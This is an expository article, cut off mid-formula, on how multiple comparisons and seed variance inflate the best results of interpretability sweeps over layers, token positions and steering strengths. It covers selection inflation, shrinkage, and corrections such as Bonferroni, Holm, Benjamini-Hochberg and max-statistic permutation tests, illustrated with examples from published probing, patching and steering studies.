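# Multiple comparisons and seed variance in interpretability sweeps over layers, token positions and intervention strengths

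## What a layer, position and strength sweep measures

In interpretability research, a sweep repeats the same measurement or intervention at many places inside a neural network, usually a large language model. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a model's outputs from the numbers the model computes to produce them. There are easily millions of these numbers for a single sentence, and a researcher trying to find, say, the model's internal record of whether a statement is true rarely knows beforehand where to look. So researchers repeat one test at every layer, at several token positions and, if the test changes those numbers, at several strengths. They often then report the place that gave the best result.

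This habit comes with two statistical problems. The first is multiple comparisons. The more places a researcher tries, the more likely one of them is to give an impressive result by chance. The second is seed variance, which is how much a result varies when the researcher reruns the experiment and changes only its random choices.

### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3 (a large model from 2020) and around 30 in small open models. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately.

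Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the outcome back in. After layer $\ell$ the stream at one position is therefore a plain sum,

$$x_\ell = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_\ell,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $f_k$ is whatever layer $k$ added. The word "activation" covers this vector and the other intermediate results of a run.

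The residual stream after layer 15 is the stream after layer 14 plus whatever layer 15 adds. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. Measurements at neighbouring layers therefore tend to be similar, so a sweep over 32 layers gives considerably fewer than 32 independent measurements.

### How probing, patching and steering fill a grid

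Researchers probe a model by testing whether a simple classifier can predict some property from its activations. In a model that adds two numbers, for example, the property could be whether a column of digits produces a carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the standard set-up for this case, in which a separate linear classifier for each layer is trained on one set of sums and tested on another. This gives one accuracy per layer, or a table of accuracies if researchers also probe several positions. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), a study of an older 12-layer model, reports probes for the grammatical pattern of a sentence at five kinds of token, such as the subject and the verb, which gives 60 accuracies. They are near the chance level of 25% at layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 onwards.

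The choice of position can matter as much as the choice of layer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), probes that predict whether a model's answer is wrong often did better on the tokens of the answer than on the last token of the output, which had been the usual choice. A good probe score shows that the information can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The other two methods test whether it does by intervening on the computation.

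Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the common practice in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations from the Louvre prompt. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". The last step is to sweep, which means repeating this for all activations of interest. Patching the residual stream at each layer and position gives a grid of numbers, usually drawn as a heat map.

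Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. In the most common version the direction is a difference between two averages: the mean activation over examples that show a behaviour, minus the mean over examples that do not. With $v$ for this direction and $h$ for the residual stream at the chosen layer, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

and the number $\alpha$ is the strength. Too small a strength does nothing visible, and too large a one tends to turn the text into nonsense, so strength becomes one more thing to search over.

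Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe such a search in full in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. One behaviour they studied is short-sightedness about rewards, such as choosing a quiz now for one dollar over a quiz next week for two. At each of 22 layers (10 to 31), they built a steering vector from 300 multiple-choice examples and added it at the token just before the answer letter, with strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. This made 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. They picked the best layer and strength on 50 examples and reported the accuracy on another 50. For Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, the share of short-sighted answers rose from 24% without steering to 98% at the selected setting.

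Even this search is part of a larger one. Hundia and colleagues left out the layers below 10 because other people's sweeps had already found them hard to steer. When they moved from multiple choice to free text, they also tried building the vector from the average over the response tokens, from the last response token, and from the last prompt token.

A cell here is one combination of layer, token position and strength. Basic probing and patching have no strength setting, so their cells have only a layer and a position. Each cell holds one number, such as an accuracy or the rate of a behaviour, averaged over a set of examples.

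The set of examples scored in each cell is often small. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, built an art installation in which a model retells a Joseph Conrad novella and steering moves the prose between calm and storm. They tried 28 layers and 8 strengths, which gave 224 cells, and generated 20 passages in each. Those 20 passages cover four combinations of starting mood and steering direction, so each square in their heat maps averages five passages. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested fewer cells. They used two layers and five strengths, with five questions per cell, and then searched more finely around the best strength. With a fixed budget of model runs, testing more cells leaves fewer examples for each, which makes the scores being compared noisier.

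### An example with 800 cells

Suppose a researcher wants to steer a 32-layer model towards a behaviour that it shows on half of all prompts without intervention. The researcher tries 5 token positions and 5 strengths at each layer, which gives 32 × 5 × 5 = 800 cells, and counts how often the behaviour occurs on 100 prompts in each cell. The sweep takes 80,000 responses.

How far can one of these rates be off by luck? The standard error answers this. It is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that the researcher would get from an unlimited supply of similar prompts. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts it is

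$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05.$$

In a cell where steering has no effect, the measured rate will still vary around 0.50, falling between 0.40 and 0.60 about 96% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. Hundia and colleagues use test sets of 50 prompts, which gives a rate near 0.50 a standard error of about 0.07. They acknowledge that small splits limit the precision of individual estimates, and base their conclusions on medians over 15 pairs of model and behaviour.

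The null hypothesis for a single cell is that steering at that layer, position and strength has no effect, leaving the rate at 0.50. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a cell shows the behaviour on 60 of its 100 prompts, the p-value for an increase is about 0.03, the probability of a count of 60 or more when steering does nothing. People often misread this as a 3% chance that steering does nothing, but that chance also depends on how plausible the null hypothesis was to begin with. The p-value of 0.03 is valid only if the researcher chose the cell before looking at the other 799.

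Some of the noise comes from choices that a computer makes at random, such as which 100 prompts to take from a larger pool, or which words to output if the model draws each word from a probability distribution instead of always taking the likeliest. A seed is a number that fixes these choices, so the same seed gives the same draw again. The standard error of 0.05 estimates how much a cell's value would vary if the researcher drew new prompts. It doesn't include variation from anything that stayed fixed during the sweep, such as the examples used to compute the steering vector or the training run that produced the model, which have their own seeds.

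### Existence, size and location

Suppose the best of the 800 cells is layer 14, at the last token of the prompt, with strength 3, and its rate is 0.66. A paper could draw at least three different claims from this: that steering can change the behaviour, that steering raises its rate by 16 percentage points, or that the model represents the behaviour at layer 14. Papers tend to move from one claim to the next within a paragraph, though the claims need different evidence and one can be false while another is true.

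The weakest claim is that an effect exists somewhere in the grid. Its null hypothesis is that the true rate is 0.50 in all 800 cells. A single cell with a real effect makes the claim true, even if it isn't the cell in the headline. The test has to account for how many cells the researcher looked at.

A claim about size concerns the true rate in the reported cell. If that cell was selected because it had the largest of 800 noisy measurements, it probably ranked first partly by chance, and its measured effect is on average too high. This excess is selection inflation. The existence claim can still be true when the size is inflated, as when a real effect of 5 points is reported as 16.

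The effect size measured in a sweep also depends on the task, so it may not hold for other prompts. Subbiah and colleagues first scored their steering vectors with the same kind of questions and the same automated judge that they had used to choose layer and strength, and called this the "best case scenario". When they applied the vectors to summaries and emails, many traits came through much more weakly, though a few, such as writing in the style of a tweet, came through more strongly.

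A claim about location compares cells, so it is harder to support than it looks. If layer 14 reaches 0.66 and layer 15 reaches 0.63, the gap of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.07 (for independent errors; the figure differs if both cells use the same prompts), so these scores are no reason to favour layer 14. The same problem arose in the storm project, where Wei and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 28 layers to predict how stormy a human reader had found a passage. The final layer did best, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between prediction and rating, against about 0.01 for a probe trained on shuffled ratings. This leaves little doubt that the activations carry the information. But the scores were nearly flat across layers, so it means very little that the final layer scored highest.

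Steering can also work well at layers other than the best one. Hundia and colleagues tested a shortcut that picks a layer without any steering, by measuring how far apart the two groups of training activations lie along the steering direction. In 10 of their 15 multiple-choice comparisons, the shortcut's layer scored differently from the best layer in the full sweep, so the two must have been different layers. In those 10, steering at the shortcut's layer still achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's gain. Steering evidently has much the same effect at several layers, which makes it easier to find a layer that works but harder to say where in the model a behaviour is located.

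Even with more prompts, the apparent location of an effect can depend on which score is used. Heimersheim and Nanda plot one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium under several scores, using a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The rank of the right answer among all candidate words jumps around layer 15. Its probability jumps around layer 17, although the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one rises only modestly there.

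The direction of patching also affects what a sweep finds. Suppose component C needs correct input from both A and B. A researcher can start from a run on the wrong prompt and restore one component at a time. Restoring only A or only B has no effect because the other is still wrong, so the sweep finds only C. If the researcher instead starts from a run on the right prompt and breaks one component at a time, the sweep finds all three. The two sweeps of the same circuit would disagree even with no sampling noise. This is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda class sweeps as exploratory. A sweep suggests which parts of the model may be involved, and a separate confirmatory experiment, which typically patches many components together, tests whether the proposed set accounts for the behaviour.

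## Why the best result of a sweep overstates the effect

Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If steering does nothing, a single cell that the researcher chose in advance will still pass this threshold about one time in twenty. For a whole sweep the risk is much higher. Suppose a researcher runs $m$ independent tests, each with a probability $\alpha$ of a false positive. One test avoids a false positive with probability $1-\alpha$, and all $m$ avoid it with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$, so the probability of at least one is

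$$1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

If steering has no effect anywhere and the tests are independent, one test at each of 32 layers with $\alpha = 0.05$ gives a $1 - 0.95^{32} = 0.81$ chance of at least one false positive. For the 800 cells of the running example, the chance is practically 1, and about 40 cells will look significant on average.

Neighbouring layers in a real sweep are correlated, so false positives come in clusters. This lowers the chance of getting at least one false positive, but the average number stays at 40.

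Even a very small p-value can come from luck if the sweep is large enough. The best cell in the running example showed the behaviour on 66 of its 100 prompts. If steering does nothing, a given cell has a probability of about 0.0009 of reaching 66 or more, so anyone shown only this cell would have good reason to believe in the effect. But among 800 independent cells, the probability that at least one reaches 66 is $1-(1-0.0009)^{800}$, or about one half.

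### How far luck lifts the best cell

In other words, 0.66 is roughly what the best of 800 cells should show when nothing is happening in any of them. This follows from a general result about the largest of many errors. If each measurement is off by a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of $m$ errors is on average at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof. Let $M$ be the largest of the errors $X_1, \dots, X_m$, and pick any positive number $\delta$. The exponential function curves upwards, so $e^{\delta\,\mathbb{E}[M]}$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{\delta M}]$, which is Jensen's inequality. The largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum, so $\mathbb{E}[e^{\delta M}]$ is at most the sum of the terms $\mathbb{E}[e^{\delta X_i}]$. For a normal error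 with mean zero, each of these terms equals $e^{\sigma^2\delta^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\delta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln m}{\delta} + \frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\delta = \sqrt{2\ln m}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. The argument doesn't require independent errors, so the bound also holds when errors are correlated across layers.

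For sweeps of ordinary size the bound is rather generous. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the true average for the largest of four independent errors at 1.03 standard errors, where the bound gives 1.67. A closer approximation for independent errors appears in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper about random walks on graphs:

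$$\mathbb{E}[M] \approx \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln m} - \frac{\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\ln m}}\right), \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

The subtracted term shrinks slowly and is still 0.45 standard errors at 800 cells. The table applies these results to the running example, where 100 prompts per cell give a standard error of 0.05. The third column holds exact averages rather than the approximation.

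| Independent cells | Chance of at least one false positive at 0.05 | Average largest error, in standard errors | Upper bound $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ | Average best rate if every true rate is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 0.59 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 0.60 |
| 110 | 0.996 | 2.54 | 3.07 | 0.63 |
| 800 | above 0.999 | 3.18 | 3.66 | 0.66 |

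Searching 800 cells instead of 32 raises the best rate by only 0.06. The number of prompts in each cell matters more. If the researcher divides the same 80,000 responses among 32 cells, with 2,500 prompts in each, the standard error falls to 0.01, and the best of 32 cells with no effect shows a rate of about 0.52. However, a sweep over layers alone may miss the one position or strength at which steering works.

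Even a moderate sweep can produce a large apparent effect when each cell has few prompts. Hundia and colleagues searched 110 cells with 50 examples in each. If the cells were independent and every true rate were 0.50, the highest observed rate in a search of that size would average about 0.68. Their published accuracies are not inflated in this way because they come from separate examples.

### When some cells have real effects

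Usually steering does something in at least some cells. The best cell is then partly good and partly lucky, and the problem is to estimate how much of its score is luck. Suppose the true gains vary from cell to cell around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$, and each measured gain $y$ adds an error with standard deviation $e$. If both are normally distributed, the expected true gain of a cell is

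$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(y-\mu).$$

The fraction is the share of the variation between measured gains that comes from real differences. Multiplying by it pulls each measurement towards the average, a correction called shrinkage. If the average gain is zero and both standard deviations are 0.05, the fraction is one half, so a measured gain of 0.16 has an expected true value of 0.08.

The correction is large because a measured gain of 0.16 can arise in many ways, and most involve some luck. A true gain of 0.16 with no error requires an effect 3.2 standard deviations above average. A true gain of 0.08 with an error of 0.08 requires the effect and the error each to be 1.6 standard deviations above average, which is about 13 times as likely.

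The fraction doesn't depend on how many cells the researcher tried, but a larger sweep produces a higher top score and therefore a larger overstatement. With 800 independent cells and the same standard deviations, the best measured gain averages 0.22, while the true gain of that cell averages 0.11. So the search did find a cell well above average, but it would be a mistake to report the measured gain as its effect.

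Under the same assumptions, the average selection inflation for the best of $m$ cells is

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_m,$$

where $\kappa_m$ is the average largest error from the table. Take 32 cells with a standard error of 0.05. If no cell has an effect, the inflation is 0.10. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 0.05 it falls to 0.07, and if they have one of 0.15 it falls to 0.03. When the real differences between cells are large, the winner usually wins because it really is better.

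A researcher can estimate $s$ from the sweep itself by subtracting the variance that sampling error explains from the variance of the measured rates. Hu and Tang tested a version of this on language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a model writes four new versions of its instruction, scores them on a small set of tasks, and keeps the best if it beats the current one, which is statistically much like choosing the best of four layers. Hu and Tang also scored the candidates on 600 tasks that played no part in the choice. With 16 selection tasks, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was too high by 5.0 percentage points on average. Shrinking it with a fraction estimated from the selection scores brought it within 0.6 points of the held-out value. However, the estimate from any single run was imprecise, so this is better evidence that the method works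 on average than that it works on one sweep.

The effects may also not be normally distributed. A few of the rewritten instructions did very badly, which made the true effects look more spread out without making the top scores any more reliable, so the normal formula shrank the winner too little. Steering sweeps probably have the same problem, because the highest strengths often ruin the text and push the rate far down. A few such cells would increase the estimate of $s$ and make the best cell look more reliable than it is.

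### A best layer against a baseline that has only one

Inflation distorts a comparison when it raises one side more than the other. This often happens because a network has many layers to choose from, while the simple baseline is measured once. Suppose every layer of a 25-layer network has the same true score as the baseline, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. The baseline's single measurement is right on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the network's 25 measurements is too high by an average of 1.97 standard errors, so the network appears to lead by about 0.04.

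Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tried to measure this advantage in speech models. They asked whether trained models capture the acoustic layout of vowels better than simple spectral features, such as the energy of a recording in each frequency band. Phoneticians place each vowel on a plane by its two lowest resonant frequencies, which gives correct distances between vowels that don't depend on any model. For each of 15 languages, Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the distances between vowels in a model's activations and correlated this ranking with the ranking of distances on the plane, where a perfect match scores 1. The median score was 0.90 for eight trained speech and audio models and 0.85 for three sets of spectral features.

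Those scores came from the best of each trained model's 13 or 25 layers for each language, while the spectral features had no layers to choose from. The best layer also varied by language, and for HuBERT-large it ranged from the first to the last. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore repeated the comparison using the same relative depth for every model, and report that none of 32 paired comparisons survived the change.

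They estimate that almost half of the lead was due to selection. In a simulation, choosing the best layer inflated the score by 5.2% of the interval between the median score of untrained networks, 0.502, and a perfect score of 1. That interval is 0.498 wide, so the inflation was 0.026, which is 46% of the median gap of 0.0564 between the models and the baselines.

The zero out of 32 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. At the fixed depth, the gap between the two groups shrinks by 0.024 from about 0.047, so the trained models are still ahead. According to an appendix, no baseline contests a model in speech under either way of choosing the layer. Whatever "survive" means here, failing to survive can't mean that the baselines caught up. The 46% fits the other figures better, since the fixed depth removes about half of the gap, but it is imprecise. The 95% interval for the shrinkage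 runs from 0.004 to 0.060, or from less than a tenth of the gap to more than all of it.

When every model is read at one fixed depth, the drop in score can reflect more than the loss of lucky layer choices. The speech comparison used a layer 5% of the way through each network, which may really be worse than a later one, so part of the drop may be a true difference between layers. Khaous and Wisniewski acknowledge that matched depth is only one possible control, and they use it to gauge the size of the advantage without claiming to have removed it.

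A smaller experiment of theirs on images helps to separate the two parts. The images show simple shapes generated from known factors, so the correct distances are exact. DINOv2, a trained vision model, scored 0.629 at its best layer for each test condition and 0.448 at the fixed depth. When Khaous and Wisniewski chose the layer by leave-one-out, using the other conditions, it scored 0.530. On these numbers a little over half of the drop came from choosing and scoring on the same condition, and the rest came from a depth that didn't suit the model. (Some of the first part could be real too, if different conditions have different best layers.)

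The raw pixels of the same images, with no model, scored 0.693. Of the three trained models, only ResNet-50 beat that, scoring 0.731 at its best layer. When the layer was chosen by leave-one-out instead, ResNet-50 scored 0.605, and no trained model beat the pixels.

Comparisons between small and large models can have the same imbalance, because larger models usually have more layers. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, studied whether information about spelling grows with model size. In preliminary runs they probed every fourth layer and took the best result. This meant they tested more layers in deeper models, so part of any growth could have been an artefact. For the final version they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model.

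### When the inflation is small

The final version also gives some of the best evidence that selection inflation can be small. Acharya and colleagues trained probes on 16 models to read properties such as the last letter of a word. They divided the words into three groups and chose the layer for each group by its accuracy on the other two. Accuracy at the best layer was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than under this rule, depending on the task. They acknowledge that the probes used to choose the layer for one group had been trained partly on that group, so the true inflation could be slightly larger.

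A gap this small is about what we would expect from the sample size. Each task had about 800 examples, so an accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015. Even if the 12 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best layer's measured accuracy would be too high by only about 0.025 on average. With 100 examples, the same calculation gives 0.07.

Hu and Tang varied the number of selection tasks. When a model accepted a new instruction in the first round, the gain on those tasks exceeded the held-out gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 tasks, 3.2 points with 64, and 0.1 points with 256. These averages cover 72 decisions in all, and individual settings differed from them by several points. The excess was larger when the models continued for many rounds with the same tasks. After the last round, the score on the selection tasks was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy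 with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. Researchers who keep adjusting a sweep on the same prompts will probably see a similar excess.

How much the best result overstates the effect also depends on the shape of the results across layers. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict how badly a model would do on each token, beyond what the model's confidence already shows. He shortlisted layers using one probe seed, then chose the layer with the best average over seven other seeds. For 12 models, he checked the chosen layer on separate test data. The test score differed from the original by 4.3% on average. The largest difference was 14.1%, in a model whose correlation fell from 0.275 to 0.236.

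That 4.3% does not isolate selection inflation, because it averages absolute differences, which counts scores that rose as well as scores that fell, and because the test used three new probe seeds as well as new data. Selection should push test scores down, and they were lower in 9 of the 12 models. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 9 of 12 would be lower about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of any inflation.

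The layer profiles help explain why the differences were small. In Carmichael's tested models, the three best layers scored within 0.015 of each other, and scores changed smoothly over much of the network's depth. Large independent errors would have made the curve jagged. An error shared by all layers, for instance because the test examples happen to be easy, moves the whole curve up or down, but it doesn't change which layer scores highest, so it causes no selection inflation. Close scores at only two or three neighbouring layers are weaker evidence that selection inflation is small, because neighbours share much of their error and a distant layer might still have scored highest by luck.

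The choice of layer can matter even when scores vary little across layers. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average but by 0.191 in one case.

Selection is unlikely to create a large effect, but it can still exaggerate one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes probes that detect when a question leaves out information needed to answer it. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The weakest of the main results, chosen from a full sweep over layers, is 0.686 on 423 examples, or 7.2 standard errors above chance. If 49 independent layers carried no information, the best would score about 0.56 on average, or 2.2 standard errors above chance, so luck in choosing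 the layer can't explain the result. In the worst case, though, luck could account for nearly a third of the measured lead over chance.

In another set of results in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, every layer after the embedding scored between 0.885 and 0.934 in all four models tested, so the choice of layer could have changed the result by at most 0.05. The paper also reports that its probes work poorly on some kinds of question they were not trained on. That test used the best layer for each kind, which can only make transfer look better than it is, so selection can't explain the poor scores.

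## Significance tests that account for the whole sweep

Particle physicists searching for a particle of unknown mass have the same problem, because they scan many masses and the highest peak may be noise. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes local from global p-values. A local p-value is calculated as if the best location were the only one tested. A global p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme somewhere in the search when there is no effect anywhere. For the best of the 800 cells in the running example, the local p-value is 0.0009 and, if the cells are independent, the global p-value is about 0.5.

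### Correlated layers

Layers are not independent, since each one only adds to the residual stream and researchers usually score them all on the same prompts. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared the layers of Mistral-7B by how far apart they place different demographic groups. These distances correlate at 0.90 between layers 1 and 2, and at 0.78 between either of them and layer 11. The correlations measure similarity between activations, not errors, but scores from similar activations on the same prompts will usually have similar errors.

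Suppose the errors of any two layers have correlation $r$. Each error then has a part that all layers share and a part of its own. Only the separate parts affect which layer comes first, and they have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$. The average largest error is therefore

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r}\;\kappa_m,$$

where $\kappa_m$ is the value for $m$ independent errors. For 32 independent layers it is 2.07 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.53 it falls to 1.42, which is the value for 8 independent layers. In the running example, the best rate that we would expect from 32 layers with no effect falls from 0.60 to about 0.57. If the 32 layers behaved exactly like 8 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at 0.05 would fall from 0.81 to 0.34.

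Nobody knows the effective number of layers beforehand. Correlations between layers in a real network weaken with distance, and they differ between probing and patching. A researcher who corrects for 8 tests when the sweep is equivalent to 20 will get too many false positives. It is safer to use a correction that holds under any correlation, or one that takes the correlation from the data.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

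The Bonferroni correction compares each of $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$ instead of $\alpha$. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests, at or below $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds however the tests are correlated.

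The Bonferroni threshold for 32 layers is 0.05/32 = 0.0016, and a layer at 66 out of 100 passes it with a p-value of 0.0009. For 800 cells the threshold is 0.00006, so 66 fails and a cell would need 70. Grosso and colleagues call Bonferroni needlessly conservative for correlated tests, because it counts every extra layer as a full additional test even if that layer repeats its neighbour.

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate under any correlation, and it never finds fewer results than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose $m_0$ of the layers have no effect. When the method reaches the first of these layers, at least $m_0$ p-values remain, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires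 at least one of these layers to have a p-value below $\alpha/m_0$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results it declares significant. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and declares the results with the $k$ smallest p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers any correlation.

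A sweep over five layers might give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.2. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 for every layer, so one layer is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so three are significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so four are significant.

The choice of correction depends on how the researcher will use the results. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of layers for further study, where a few false leads do little harm. It limits the expected share of false positives on the list, so it protects less against a false positive at any single layer. If 20 neighbouring layers have a real effect, one or two false positives elsewhere barely change that share. A claim about a particular layer outside that group therefore needs Holm or a similar correction.

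All three methods need a value for $m$, and it isn't always obvious what to count. A team that sweeps 32 layers for each of six behaviours in three models could count the tests in one sweep or in all 18. Grosso and colleagues point out that an excess worth a graduate student's attention in one analysis may be unremarkable to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds. Particle physicists conventionally correct for the search range of the analysis itself, and Grosso and colleagues insist that authors state that range. A corrected p-value from a layer sweep is also hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know whether the correction covers the positions, strengths and behaviours as well.

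### The max-statistic permutation test

A max-statistic permutation test uses the researcher's own data to estimate how high the best cell in the sweep tends to score when there is no effect. For a patching sweep, the data are a table with a row for each prompt pair and a column for each layer. Each entry is how much patching at that layer shifted the output for that pair.

1. At each layer, divide the mean shift by its standard error. This ratio is called $t$. Record the largest $t$ over all layers.
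2. Draw a random sign, plus or minus, for each prompt pair. Multiply that pair's shifts by its sign in every layer at once.
3. Recompute $t$ at every layer and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, or go through every combination of signs if there are few enough.
5. The corrected p-value of a layer is the share of sign combinations, including the original one, whose largest $t$ is at least as high as that layer's own $t$.

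Flipping signs makes sense because, if patching has no systematic effect, a pair's shifts should be equally likely to have the opposite signs. Using the same sign across a row preserves the correlation between layers. If all 32 layers were copies of each other, the largest $t$ would equal the $t$ of any single layer, so testing 32 layers would not raise the threshold for significance. Using a separate sign for each layer would treat the layers as independent and usually make the test too strict.

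Here is a case with two layers and five prompt pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Mean | Standard error | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 14.1 |

Layer A has twice the mean shift, but all of it comes from one pair. There are $2^5 = 32$ ways to assign signs to the five pairs. Layer B's $t$ reaches 14.1 only when every pair keeps its original sign, and the next highest $t$ in either layer is 1.8, so Layer B's corrected p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Layer A's $t$ is 1.0, and at least one layer has a $t$ that high in 17 of the 32 assignments, so Layer A's corrected p-value is 0.53.

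Dividing by the standard error keeps the erratic layer A from hiding the steady layer's effect here. If the researcher had used the largest mean shift as the statistic, layer A would have shown a mean of 2.0 in half of the assignments, so both layers would have had a corrected p-value of 0.5.

With five pairs, the p-value cannot fall below 1/32, however strong the effect. A Bonferroni correction for just two layers would have doubled layer B's p-value to 1/16, and with 32 layers, no result from five pairs could be significant after the correction.

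For probes, the researcher shuffles the labels instead of the signs and retrains the probe at every layer on the same shuffled labels. The researcher also has to repeat the rest of the search on each shuffle. For example, if they tried a coarse set of strengths and then searched more finely around the best one, they have to run both stages each time. Physicists similarly run their full analysis on simulated data that contains no new particle.

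### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

Robbani used these tests to study whether a language model encodes how opinions differ between groups of people, and whether it uses that information when it answers as a member of one. The study covers 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 or Asian Hindus. The groups fall into six types according to which two attributes they combine, such as age and party.

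For each type, Robbani measured how far apart the groups are in real answers to Pew surveys and how far apart they are in the model's activations, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The sweep covered 1,089 locations: 33 points in the residual stream, 32 MLP outputs and 1,024 attention heads. (An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part.)

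To correct for the choice among heads, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data 2,000 times, recomputed all 1,024 correlations each time and kept the highest. Depending on the type, this highest correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32 across shuffles, and its 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.46. The highest correlation in the real data was above the 95th percentile for all six types. The corrected p-value was below 0.0005 for four types, 0.0025 for another, and 0.0155 for the sixth, race and religion.

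These p-values support the claim that some heads match the survey, but they don't correct the size of the match for picking the best head. For age and party, the winning head scored 0.74. When Robbani chose heads on one part of the data and scored them on another, the scores were between 0.59 and 0.63.

The study's claim about head 16 in layer 11 is weaker than it looks. The head correlates with the survey in all six types, at 0.33 to 0.67, and Robbani reports that each result survives a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads. But the test used 1,000 shuffles, so the p-value can't be below about 0.001, and multiplying that by 1,024 for the correction gives more than 1. Passing would take more than 20,000 shuffles. The head's score of 0.33 for race and religion is also below the lowest threshold from the max-statistic test. Robbani describes the head as fixed in advance but acknowledges that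 it drew attention because it kept appearing among the ten best.

The patching sweep tested whether the model uses this information. Robbani gave the model a persona from one group and a survey question, then, at the token that states the persona's identity, replaced the output of all 32 heads in one layer with activations from a persona of another group. The score is how far the predicted answers moved towards the second group's real answers, compared with patching a randomly chosen layer. Robbani repeated this at all 32 layers, using 12 pairs of personas and 20 questions per pair for each type.

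That makes 240 questions, but they are not 240 independent results. The 20 questions for one pair share the same two personas and whatever is peculiar to them. If results within a pair have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ questions in groups of $k$ carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

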